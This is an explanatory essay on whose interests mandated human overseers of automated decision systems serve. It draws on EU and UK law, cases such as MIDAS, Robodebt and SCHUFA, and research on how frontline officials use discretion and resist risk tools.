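# Whose interests do mandated human overseers of AI serve?

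## What do the laws require of a human overseer, and whom are they meant to protect?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a person the job of checking, approving, overruling or stopping an AI system's output. Many laws require it when AI is used for serious decisions about people. A bank may let software score a loan applicant, or a welfare agency may let it flag a suspicious claim, provided that a human takes part in the decision or can reverse it. Such a rule is a human-review mandate, and the person who fills the role is the overseer. Legislators usually defend these mandates as protection for the people the decisions affect, but those people rarely choose the overseer and do not pay the overseer's wages. It is an open question whether an overseer whom another party hires, pays and appraises has much reason to act for them.

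The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency once used a system called MIDAS to find fraudulent claims. As Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) recount in *Humans in the Loop*, MIDAS flagged a claimant, sent a questionnaire to a mailbox that the claimant often did not monitor, treated silence as grounds for a fraud charge, and then began to take money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings made without any human involvement were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between the two figures does not measure exactly how much review helped, but many false accusations still got past a reviewer. After a class action, the state undertook to involve a human in every fraud determination.

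When such a system flags a claimant and a reviewer looks at the file, four parties have a stake in what the reviewer does. The claimant, who is the affected person, wants someone to examine the accusation on its facts. The agency, which is the deployer because it uses the system, wants to recover money from fraudsters and close cases cheaply. The reviewer has a caseload, a supervisor and a job to keep. The public pays for the benefits, and it loses both when fraud succeeds and when the state wrongly garnishes an honest person's wages.

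Economists call the party who wants a task done the principal, and the party who does it the agent. The agent may have other interests, and moral hazard is the risk that the agent will shirk because the principal cannot see how hard the agent is working. For example, a reviewer who spends forty minutes on a file and one who clicks "approve" after a glance may leave the same entry in the record. An arrangement is incentive-compatible if agents do best for themselves by doing what the role requires, so that nobody has to rely on their goodwill. In human oversight, it is unclear who the principal is. The employment contract suggests that it is the deployer, while the official purpose of the mandate suggests that it is the affected person or the public.

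Well-meaning overseers can also review poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. To an outside observer, an approval based on misplaced trust looks much like rubber-stamping, where the overseer approves outputs without examining them at all. The reason for an override, a decision to depart from the AI's recommendation, is just as hard to identify, since the overseer may be acting out of care, prejudice or a wish to stay out of trouble.

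### Three ways of writing the mandate

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned contested risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by their central principle. Twenty restrict decisions made by machines alone, fourteen require that a human keep discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

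The best-known restriction on fully automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the affected person can still obtain human intervention, express a point of view, and contest the result. This intervention is "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides how the data are used, so the human comes from the side that made the decision.

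Article 22 involves two kinds of overseer. A first-degree overseer helps make the original decision and can change its outcome, as when a doctor weighs an AI diagnosis before choosing a treatment or a judge reads a risk score before setting bail. A second-degree overseer, such as an appeal reviewer or an auditor who goes through a system's logs, can only correct a decision that has already been made. If a first-degree overseer is involved, the decision no longer counts as "solely automated". The intervention that Article 22 guarantees after a decision is second-degree. Green points out that this puts the burden on the affected person, who must know of the right and have the means to use it.

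Read literally, the restriction's wording exempts any process that involves a human, so a deployer benefits from including a person whatever that person does. Green argues that this may encourage organisations to add a superficial human step to avoid the rule.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that escape in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. It was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a consumer a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer wanted to know the logic behind the score and have the data erased, according to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's summary of the judgment. SCHUFA had only produced a number, and the lender had decided on the loan, so it was unclear whether SCHUFA had "decided" anything.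 The court held that it had. The law firm Noerr explains that "decision" has a broad meaning, and that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. According to the data-law site datenrecht.ch, the court reasoned that an inadequate score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU took that premise from the German court's question.

After SCHUFA, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how closely the outcome follows the machine's output, and a loan officer's signature does little to settle the question. But the ruling sets no standard for how much the loan officer must do for the decision to count as human.

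Other policies emphasise discretion, the freedom to choose among permitted ways of handling a case. Discretion matters most for frontline officials, such as judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, who apply policy to individuals. Researchers call them street-level bureaucrats. These policies allow an algorithm to advise officials as long as they remain free to disagree. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, on the basis that each judge decides how much weight to give the score.

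All ten documents about contested American tools stress human discretion, and several come from the bodies that built or adopted the tools. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm that predicts whether child welfare authorities will remove a child from home. When critics worried that the algorithm would decide cases by itself, the county's human services department replied that its supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". That may well be accurate, but it also makes the supervisors' discretion an argument for using the algorithm, and they could be held responsible if a screening goes wrong. Green concludes from such examples that oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for harm onto low-level staff. This conclusion rests partly on evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, which is separate from what the policies prescribe.

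The third group of policies is meant to prevent human review that is only a formality. A 2020 Washington State law allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". That year the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advised that a decision does not escape Article 22 merely because a human has rubber-stamped it. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

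Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven documents, but did find three recurring components. The overseer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. The third comes closest to requiring effort, but none of them gives the overseer a reason to make that effort.

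### The AI Act's overseer

The European Union's 2024 AI Act describes the role in much more detail. It splits responsibility between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. Some are stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Others are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers.

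Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, states a purpose. Oversight should avert threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, or keep them as small as possible, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. The provider must then deliver the system in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

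- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can seriously harm the affected person.

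Article 26, in the same European Commission edition, covers the deployer's role. Paragraph 2 obliges deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Subject to other laws, the deployer therefore chooses who oversees, how many cases each person handles, whom they report to and how they are judged. Paragraph 11 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but Article 26 gives those people no part in choosing the overseer.

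None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were running late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A welfare agency that installs a scoring system in early 2027 and does not substantially modify it could therefore wait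 until 2030 to comply, and a private lender in the same position might never have to.

The same amendment softened providers' and deployers' general duty on AI literacy. They previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. The amendment did not change the stricter wording on overseers in Article 26(2).

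Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found no explanation in the drafting history for why it names this bias but not others, such as algorithm aversion. They suggest that the legislature may prefer to tolerate human mistakes rather than let power over decisions shift to machines. But an overseer who corrects a sound output too readily imposes costs on the deployer and may also violate the rights of the person whom the decision concerns.

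Their more serious complaint is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but psychological research also traces the bias to workload, training, accountability for outcomes and the social environment at work, most of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may reduce the duty to a notice telling overseers that the bias exists. The warning seems well founded, since a notice would do little for a caseworker with two hundred files to clear by Friday, and the provider has no control over that workload.

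### What the human is there for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price show that legislators want human overseers for many reasons besides catching machine errors, and rarely state which. They give an illustrative list of nine possible roles. Counting the errors an overseer catches is therefore not always enough to judge how well they do the job.

The most obvious role of a human overseer is correction, which covers more than factual mistakes. A program's estimate of a treatment's risk may be based on the assumption that blood transfusions are available; a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust it. An overseer may also correct for bias, where an output fits the data but reproduces a pattern that society rejects. The second role is resilience, as when a pilot takes over from a failing autopilot. The third is justification, which means giving reasons that make the decision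 legitimate to the people it affects.

The remaining six roles have less to do with getting the answer right. A human may be there to respect the dignity of the affected person, to carry liability or blame, to stand in as proof that something has been done, to slow the process down, or to serve as an interface between the system and its users. A human may also be what the paper calls a "warm body", whose presence preserves a human job.

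These purposes serve different people. Protecting dignity serves the affected person, since a claimant may value being heard by a human even if the result stays the same. Preserving jobs helps workers and their unions. Accountability may help affected people by giving them someone to hold responsible, but it can also help the deployer by giving it someone to blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with another vessel, which killed ten sailors after a confusing navigation system let the wrong station take control of the steering. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

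The purposes can also conflict within a single review. An overseer who listens patiently to a claimant and then confirms a mistaken refusal may have honoured the claimant's dignity but has failed to correct the error. One who never overrides anything corrects no errors but may still serve very well as a warm body. An overseer can therefore fail the affected person and still do exactly what another party wanted from the mandate, so a low override rate alone cannot show that the mandate has failed.

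In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein describes laws as casting the human as a final decision-maker, the operator of a system, or an input in a supply chain. Each form sets up a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation. Goldenfein argues that in practice oversight rules work as a management tool with which organisations balance legal compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. This is an interpretation of how the rules operate, and it does not establish that deployers set out to use them that way. But it fits Article 26, which leaves the deployer to organise oversight, and the Allegheny documents, in which the supervisor's discretion was offered as an answer to the department's critics.

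### The condition the laws leave out

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives practical guidance on human oversight but no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues as necessary for effective oversight. The overseer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and "fitting intentions". The EDPS describes the last of these as a commitment to address risks while considering the interests of everyone involved, including the people affected.

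The AI Act has counterparts to the first three conditions. The override and stop powers in Article 14 supply the means, the provisions on understanding and interpreting outputs supply the information, and the "authority" in Article 26(2) partly supplies agency. The two articles contain almost nothing that corresponds to the fourth condition. Article 14 gives oversight a protective aim, but it applies that aim to the design of the system and the measures around it, and does not oblige the individual overseer to act for anyone in particular. Neither article regulates the overseer's pay, targets, promotion or protection from reprisal. Green's three components of meaningful oversight also lack a counterpart to the fourth condition. One EU law, the Platform Work Directive, protects overseers from dismissal for doing their job, but only on digital labour platforms.

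The laws reasonably leave out an overseer's motives, because an inspector can verify that a stop button exists or that a caseworker attended a course, but not what the caseworker cares about. Yet the things that shape motives, such as quotas and bonus schemes, are often easier to inspect because they are written down.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the EDPS's example of misaligned intentions, shows how a quota can undermine human oversight. Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. In the EDPS's account, they had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. To foster better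 intentions, the EDPS recommends clear roles, ethical training, a workplace culture of accountability and a voice for affected groups. Training would have been a weak remedy for staff who still had to meet those targets. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly forbid such a target, though a regulator could argue that an overseer who works under one lacks the "necessary support".

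## How do frontline officials use their discretion when no AI is involved?

Officials were putting speed ahead of care before Australia's Robodebt staff processed debt notices to meet a target. Caseworkers, police officers and teachers have long had some freedom in how they treat the people they deal with, and they have usually had more cases than time. Researchers have studied them for about half a century. Their position is similar enough to an AI overseer's for this research to count as evidence about overseers, although many overseers never meet the person whose case they review.

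Most later researchers start from Lipsky's (1980) account of American schools, courts, police forces and welfare offices in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He argued that the decisions and routines of frontline officials "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A welfare claimant, for example, gets what the caseworker decides, whatever the statute promises. Lipsky thought that many officials choose the work partly because they want to be useful, and then find that the conditions of the job make it impossible to do as they had imagined. He did not blame the gap between what the statute promises and what claimants get on laziness or callousness.

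### Too many cases and too little supervision

Lipsky begins with the observation that frontline officials have more cases than they have time for. A legal aid lawyer of the time might have 80 to 100 clients but be actively working for only about a dozen. An observer of one criminal court found that it dealt with 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less.

Lipsky doubted that more money would solve the problem, because demand for a free service tends to rise with supply. He compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where engineers added lanes to relieve congestion, but more people drove and the traffic jam returned with more cars. When Boston opened neighbourhood offices called Little City Halls, requests for city services made through complaints rose by a third. Extra staff may not help individual clients much either. If the lawyer with 100 clients passes thirty to a new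 colleague, both will still be working actively for about a dozen each, so more people get a lawyer's attention but each gets no more of it than before.

Officials must also serve goals that conflict. Welfare offices, for example, are supposed to support people's incomes and reduce dependency on welfare. Lipsky observed that legislators often leave administrators to resolve such conflicts. The need to get through the caseload can displace the other aims. Lipsky cites Martin Levin's study of criminal courts, which found that judges tended to treat clearing cases as an end in itself.

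Clients can do little about this because most of them have nowhere else to go. People are not forced to apply for welfare, but they may go hungry without it. Unlike a shop that insults its customers, a welfare office with a queue loses nothing when a claimant gives up, because another takes their place. Lipsky noticed that private doctors also neglect patients when doctors are scarce, and are much more attentive when patients have alternatives. This suggests that the client's ability to leave matters more than whether the professional works for the state. He concluded that clients have little influence on how officials understand their job, and that colleagues have much more because only they fully appreciate the pressures of the work.

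Supervisors see little of what frontline officials do. School principals rarely visit classrooms, and when they do, they give teachers enough notice to stage a performance. Managers rely on what they can count, such as arrests or closed cases, but these counts are a poor measure of quality. A rise in arrests may mean the police are working better or there is more crime. Officers can fill a quota of traffic tickets in a single day, and can lower the count of serious crimes by recording burglaries as larcenies.

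### Rationing, creaming and sorting

Officials can't use a price to hold down demand for a free service, so they ration it by making it harder to get. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) describes a morning at an American anti-poverty agency where Zacka had just started as a volunteer receptionist. The season for help with heating bills was beginning, the case managers had no spare time, and the agency had stopped seeing people without appointments. Most clients did not know this. Many had taken time off work to come, and Zacka had to send them away one after another. Turning people away like this is hardest on those who can't easily come back.

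Officials also ration their own effort. In 2004 the Netherlands tightened its criteria for disability benefits and told insurance physicians to reassess about 340,000 existing recipients in a short time. *Handling stress during policy implementation* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2013) reports that some physicians went through the client's problems less systematically and did not consult the client's own doctors. Others felt they could still do the job well, for instance because they talked to their managers. *Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances* (Tummers, 2015) quotes a Dutch insurance physician who recalled managers wanting some reassessments done quickly, by telephone and from the paperwork, without seeing the client. These physicians did much the same work as an AI overseer, because they had a file, an existing decision, a production target and the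 expertise to disagree.

"Creaming" means favouring the cases most likely to succeed. Lipsky takes his example from the sociologist Peter Blau, who studied an employment agency that began to evaluate its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs. The counsellors then focused on people who were easy to place, at the expense of those who most needed help. Creaming is hard to detect because it makes the figures look better. A 40 per cent job placement rate may be excellent for a training programme that took the hardest cases but poor for one that took the easiest.

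Creaming, or giving priority to motivated clients, may also benefit the official. *The effect of coping on job performance* (Tummers, 2015) found that frontline workers who did this tended to perform better in their jobs. The link was weaker among experienced workers, whose skills let them get results with difficult clients too. This correlation does not prove that creaming improves performance, but it gives new workers little reason to start with the most difficult clients.

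Officials also save time by sorting people into types. In one year, Boston's schools assigned 4,000 pupils to classes for children whom they called retarded, and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed. Specialists would have expected the two groups to be about the same size. Lipsky's explanation is that school staff preferred to use the first label and the city had special classes only for the first group, so the available categories shaped what staff recognised in a child.

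Finally, officials guard their freedom to decide, even against rules written to remove it. American veterans' hospitals once barred doctors from treating outpatients, except for tests and other care before an expected admission. Doctors used this exception to treat people they apparently did not intend to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, the number of supposed pre-admission patients at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme.

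The Boston Housing Authority's staff used similar methods for a different purpose. In 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, the authority ruled that staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many staff wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, the elderly white poor who lived in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to get their cases treated as emergencies, and handled everyone else's routinely. Files went missing, so staff could also favour an applicant by finding that person's file. Some project managers did not report vacancies to the central office. The integration plan failed. Frontline workers have since used similar tactics against digital systems.

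The doctors and the housing staff both exploited an exception to help people they cared about, so a reformer who wants to protect affected persons cannot simply support or oppose discretion. Managers also cannot easily take discretion away. Lipsky describes police officers who punish an unpopular captain by refusing to make vice arrests, or by enforcing the parking rules so strictly that they infuriate the public. Civil service protections make dismissal slow and expensive, although managers still control shifts, transfers and recommendations for promotion.

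Lipsky drew on observation, much of it by other researchers, and was careful not to overextend his theory. He expected officials to behave differently in a welfare office in a small, stable city, or in a legal aid office whose lawyers took only four or five cases at a time. His examples show that these habits exist in many services and why they persist, but not how common they are. The examples also often leave it unclear whether an official is cutting corners to have an easier day or to reach more people.

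### Officials who take the client's side

*Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, by Maynard-Moody and Musheno, first published in 2003, collects stories about fairness at work from American police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors, who help people with disabilities to find jobs. It contrasts two ways of describing the work. A "state agent" applies the state's rules, or evades them out of self-interest. A "citizen agent" responds to the particular person, and treats the rules as a tool or an obstacle. Many of the workers spoke as citizen agents. They told of bending rules and taking on extra work for people they thought deserved it, even when this made their own jobs harder. The workers interviewed mostly described themselves differently from the officials a reader of Lipsky might expect, who look after themselves first and their clients when they can.

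This is encouraging for affected persons whom the official thinks deserving, but it can hurt the others. Time spent on a sympathetic client is not available for anyone else. An official may also apply a rule strictly to someone who seems dishonest or ungrateful after waiving it for the previous person, and the person treated strictly will probably never find out. Lipsky noted that police officers were lenient with offenders who seemed sorry and harsh with those who showed disrespect. The Boston housing staff were also citizen agents of a sort, and their loyalty to the applicants they already knew disadvantaged Black families.

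In *Of the State, against the State*, Slee accepts that officials use their ideas about who deserves help to manage their caseloads, but finds the usual explanation of those ideas, that officials borrow society's general prejudices, incomplete. Drawing on fieldwork with public defenders, the lawyers whom the state provides for people accused of crimes, Slee argues that a worker's institutional position and professional knowledge also shape discretion. If so, a reviewer in a fraud unit and a reviewer in an appeals office might read the same file and form different opinions of the claimant, even if neither is more prejudiced than the other.

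The stories Maynard-Moody and Musheno collected are good evidence of how officials understand their work, but weaker evidence of what they usually do. People tend to remember the client for whom they broke a rule and forget the many they handled normally. They also like to look good in their own stories. And, as the two researchers stress, an official who feels like the client's agent still holds the state's power over that client.

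*Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015), a systematic review of studies from 1981 to 2014, sorts the ways frontline workers cope with stress when dealing with clients into three groups. Some workers move towards clients, for example by working overtime, bending a rule or, in one social worker's case, giving an unemployed client money for food. Some move away from clients, like a police officer who says the office is busy and asks the person to come back tomorrow. Others move against clients, like a teacher who sends pupils out of class as soon as they touch a phone. In his policy brief on the project, Tummers describes moving towards clients as coping for the client's benefit, and the other two as coping for the worker's. He gives the following rounded shares.

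| Profession | Towards clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

Tummers concludes that most frontline workers move towards clients and that the stereotype of the lazy bureaucrat is wrong. The figures for teachers and healthcare staff support this, but for social workers and police officers alike, more than 60 per cent of the coping recorded was away from clients or against them. That is worrying here because deciding on a benefit or investigating a suspected fraud is more like social work and policing than teaching.

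These percentages count instances of coping that researchers reported, so they do not mean that 38 per cent of social workers side with their clients. Researchers may also be more likely to record a social worker giving a client food money than an indifferent response. Tummers and colleagues had noted in their earlier draft that most of the literature is qualitative, which makes it hard to generalise or compare. The categories are not settled either. *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level*, a later review of 165 studies, adds a fourth family, "moving with clients", in which officials deliberately involve people in the handling of their own cases.

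Tummers also reports his research with Philip Rocco on workers who helped Americans sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. One worker said that when the computer systems failed, people worked eighteen-hour days, and that some quit but many stayed. A former regulator who commented on the study credited the government with funding organisations that already had a culture of helping. Hiring for that culture may well matter. But these workers' clients wanted insurance and their funders wanted people insured, so the workers seldom had to choose between them.

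### How the work narrows an official's outlook

Zacka, a political theorist, spent eight months at the anti-poverty agency, and his explanation relies less on self-interest than Lipsky's does. On the day he had to turn people away, a man with two screaming children shouted at him from close up. Zacka wanted to drop everything and help, but he also wanted to put the man in his place. He stared at him blankly, said he was just doing his job, and moved on. That afternoon, a case manager with a free slot told Zacka to send over anyone he thought needed to see her. This gave him real discretion, and he realised he could hide it by again saying he was just doing his job.

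Zacka came to think that these three impulses harden into lasting dispositions, which he calls indifference, enforcement and caregiving. A democratic state expects its officials to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to individual needs, and nobody can be all of these when the waiting room is full. Officials relieve the strain by narrowing their idea of the job until they can live up to it. Indifferent officials concentrate on getting through the cases, enforcers become preoccupied with rules and discipline, and caregivers put all their effort into helping particular clients. He considers this narrowing more insidious than corruption or incompetence because it can happen to skilled, dedicated officials who follow the rules.

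If Zacka is right, treating a bad reviewer as an agent who shirks is too simple, because an enforcer who assumes that most claimants are cheating may work very hard. He also objects to the assumption in principal-agent models that the people at the top know what they want, since they often give frontline staff vague or conflicting directions. Better incentives can bring reviewers closer to an agency's goal only if the agency has settled on one.

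Other research gives some support to the idea that officials adjust their thinking as well as their behaviour. *Street-level bureaucrats' cognitive coping during public service delivery* (Edri-Peer and Cohen, 2026) reviewed 129 studies and found that officials cope through empathy and compassion, but also through cynicism, emotional detachment and "othering" (treating clients as a different kind of person). These ways of coping partly overlap with Zacka's dispositions.

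Zacka did his fieldwork at one non-profit agency that ran public programmes under contract. He describes in detail what the pressure feels like and how an official might give in to it, but he doesn't measure what share of officials do. He leaves profit-making organisations out of the book because their employees often have different motives and their managers also answer to shareholders. His conclusions are therefore less likely to hold for loan reviewers at a bank than for reviewers at a welfare agency.

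### Predictions for a review role

None of these researchers set out to predict how someone would review an AI system's outputs, but their accounts imply different predictions that an agency could test. To find out whose interests a reviewer serves, the agency could add cases with deliberate errors to the reviewer's workload. Half the errors would wrong the claimant, for instance by treating a one-off payment as regular income, and half would cost the agency money. A reviewer who leans towards claimants should catch more of the first kind, and one who leans towards the agency more of the second. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid effort should miss many of both, but so would one who lacks the skill to spot them.

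On Lipsky's account, reviewers should rarely change decisions when caseloads are heavy, supervisors see only how many files each reviewer has closed, and changing a decision takes more work than approving it. They should also "cream", or choose the easy corrections, fixing a wrong date of birth in a minute but letting through a wrong income figure that would take three phone calls to check. Small cuts in workload should make little difference, since Lipsky did not expect teachers to handle discipline much differently when a class shrank from thirty pupils to twenty-five. A fair test of this account would therefore have to cut caseloads drastically. If reviewers with five files a day still missed the errors that take effort to find, overwork could not be the main reason.

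Who can object afterwards also affects which decision brings a reviewer the least trouble. If claimants can complain about a refusal but nobody complains about a wrongful payment, the reviewer may find it easier to pay. The economist Canice Prendergast has modelled this problem.

Reviewers will probably act for the agency where it measures their performance by money recovered or claims refused, and where their colleagues regard suspicion as a sign of competence. The counsellors Blau studied changed their behaviour when their agency changed what it measured. A welfare office could start counting wrongful accusations as heavily as missed fraud. If measurement drives behaviour, the same reviewers should soon catch more of the errors that hurt claimants. Lipsky would warn that they will also look for ways to improve the new figure without doing the extra checking.

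The conditions for acting on the claimant's behalf are harder to arrange. Reviewers would need enough time, colleagues who think of the work as helping, and probably some contact with the claimant. The officials in all these studies deal with people directly, and Zacka contrasts them with decision-makers who judge files in an office. An AI overseer may see only a file and a score, and so may never feel drawn to help the claimant as Maynard-Moody and Musheno's storytellers did. An agency could test this by requiring a randomly chosen group of reviewers to speak to the claimant before deciding. Maynard-Moody and Musheno's account suggests that these reviewers would correct more errors in claimants' favour, but that claimants who seemed honest and polite would benefit most. The trial would therefore need to record which claimants benefited as well as how many.

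Zacka's theory also predicts that reviewers in the same office, with the same targets and pay, will differ from one another in lasting ways, because each has settled on a different idea of the job. An account based only on incentives would not predict this. An agency that assigns files at random could check the prediction from its own records by comparing how often each reviewer departs from the recommendation and in whose favour. If the differences were large and persisted from year to year, a claimant's chances would depend partly on which reviewer was assigned the file, and changing the targets would only partly fix that.

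## When an algorithm arrives, what do frontline workers defend?

Frontline officials were defending their autonomy when Lipsky studied them, long before their agencies bought predictive software. Police forces and courts have since given officials risk scores, and researchers have watched many officials resist them. A judge who ignores a score may be protecting the defendant from a crude prediction, or may just dislike being told what to do. The defendant can gain or lose in either case, so knowing the judge's motive isn't enough to tell who benefits.

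### Foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism

In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin (2017) compared web journalists with legal professionals in the criminal courts. The two groups have little in common, but they limited the influence of algorithms on their work in similar ways. They dragged their feet, which can mean consulting a tool late or never. They gamed the algorithms, as a clerk might by changing an answer on a form until it produces the score they want. They also criticised the algorithms openly. The algorithms therefore had different effects from the ones their promoters intended.

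*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Police officers and legal professionals both feared that predictive software would devalue their experience and that managers would use it to watch them. Brayne and Christin found that people resisted through foot-dragging and "data obfuscation", which means spoiling the data a system depends on. The police were under more direct pressure to use the software, while the legal professionals could ignore it without consequences, a difference Brayne and Christin relate to hierarchy and managerial oversight. Status may therefore affect how people resist, since judges who can ignore a score have no need to spoil the data behind it.

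Ignoring a score saves the official time and leaves the affected person with whatever the official would have decided anyway, which suits a defendant only if the judge is careful. Spoiling the data mainly serves the official. If officers stop a system from recording where they patrol, their managers and any resident who later complains of harassment have less information about what they did. Gaming the system can help or hurt the affected person, and it leaves a false reason for the decision in the file.

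Open criticism is probably the most useful to affected people, because others can act on it. The officers in *The uberization of policing*, a study of predictive policing, doubted the software because of errors and bias in its input data. A defence lawyer could use these doubts if officers voiced them in public, but can't use an officer's private decision to ignore the software.

Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, make a similar argument about city government, mostly from theory. They are more hopeful that AI can help officials make better-informed decisions that are easier to trace. Where the discretion goes matters a lot to the people affected, because a defendant can address a judge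 in open court but will rarely meet the person who decided which scores count as high risk.

### A risk tool that judges left unused

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing in 2010, and the courts received one in July 2020. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), the tool adds up points for characteristics such as age and previous convictions. A defendant under 21 gets five points, for example, and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk of reconviction. Judges never see the score. After more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions, the state's sentencing commission reduced what judges see to the words "Additional Information", which appear when the risk is low or high. The words are meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, which might help identify defendants suited to a sentence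 other than prison.

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One judge phoned a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe that the county had such a tool. The commission's analysis found no matching change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so judges may use the tool even less than the interviews suggest.

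Some judges were defending their status. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, though they excluded themselves. But Pruss thinks that pride and distrust only partly explain why judges ignored the algorithm. Most accepted sentencing guidelines, many wanted more data, and a few were enthusiastic about other risk tools. They ignored this one mainly because it was meant to change a habit they saw no reason to change. Each judge already had a settled practice for when to order a report, and in many counties the report contained little that the judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. Training had also collapsed when the pandemic began, and several judges did not know where on the form to look.

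The judges saved a little time by ignoring the tool and lost nothing. Probation officers benefited more, because they would have had to write the extra reports without extra staff, and one had feared "a flood of cases". Some low-risk defendants benefited too, because a report can take 60 days or longer and they might have spent that time in jail. One judge refused to hold anyone for eight more weeks because of a computer program. A few defendants may have missed a chance of an alternative to prison, but the judges said reports hardly ever changed their minds about a sentence. The officials' convenience and the defendants' interests mostly coincided here, largely because the tool was of so little use.

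Discretion can also shift to the probation officers who prepare the reports. Pruss learned that they had enormous freedom in doing so, and that in one county they even recommended a sentence.

Other American judges have followed risk tools selectively, with worse results. Pruss recounts research on a tool that Kentucky introduced to reform bail. Judges there ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. But by departing from the tool, they also spared young defendants some of the longer sentences it would have produced.

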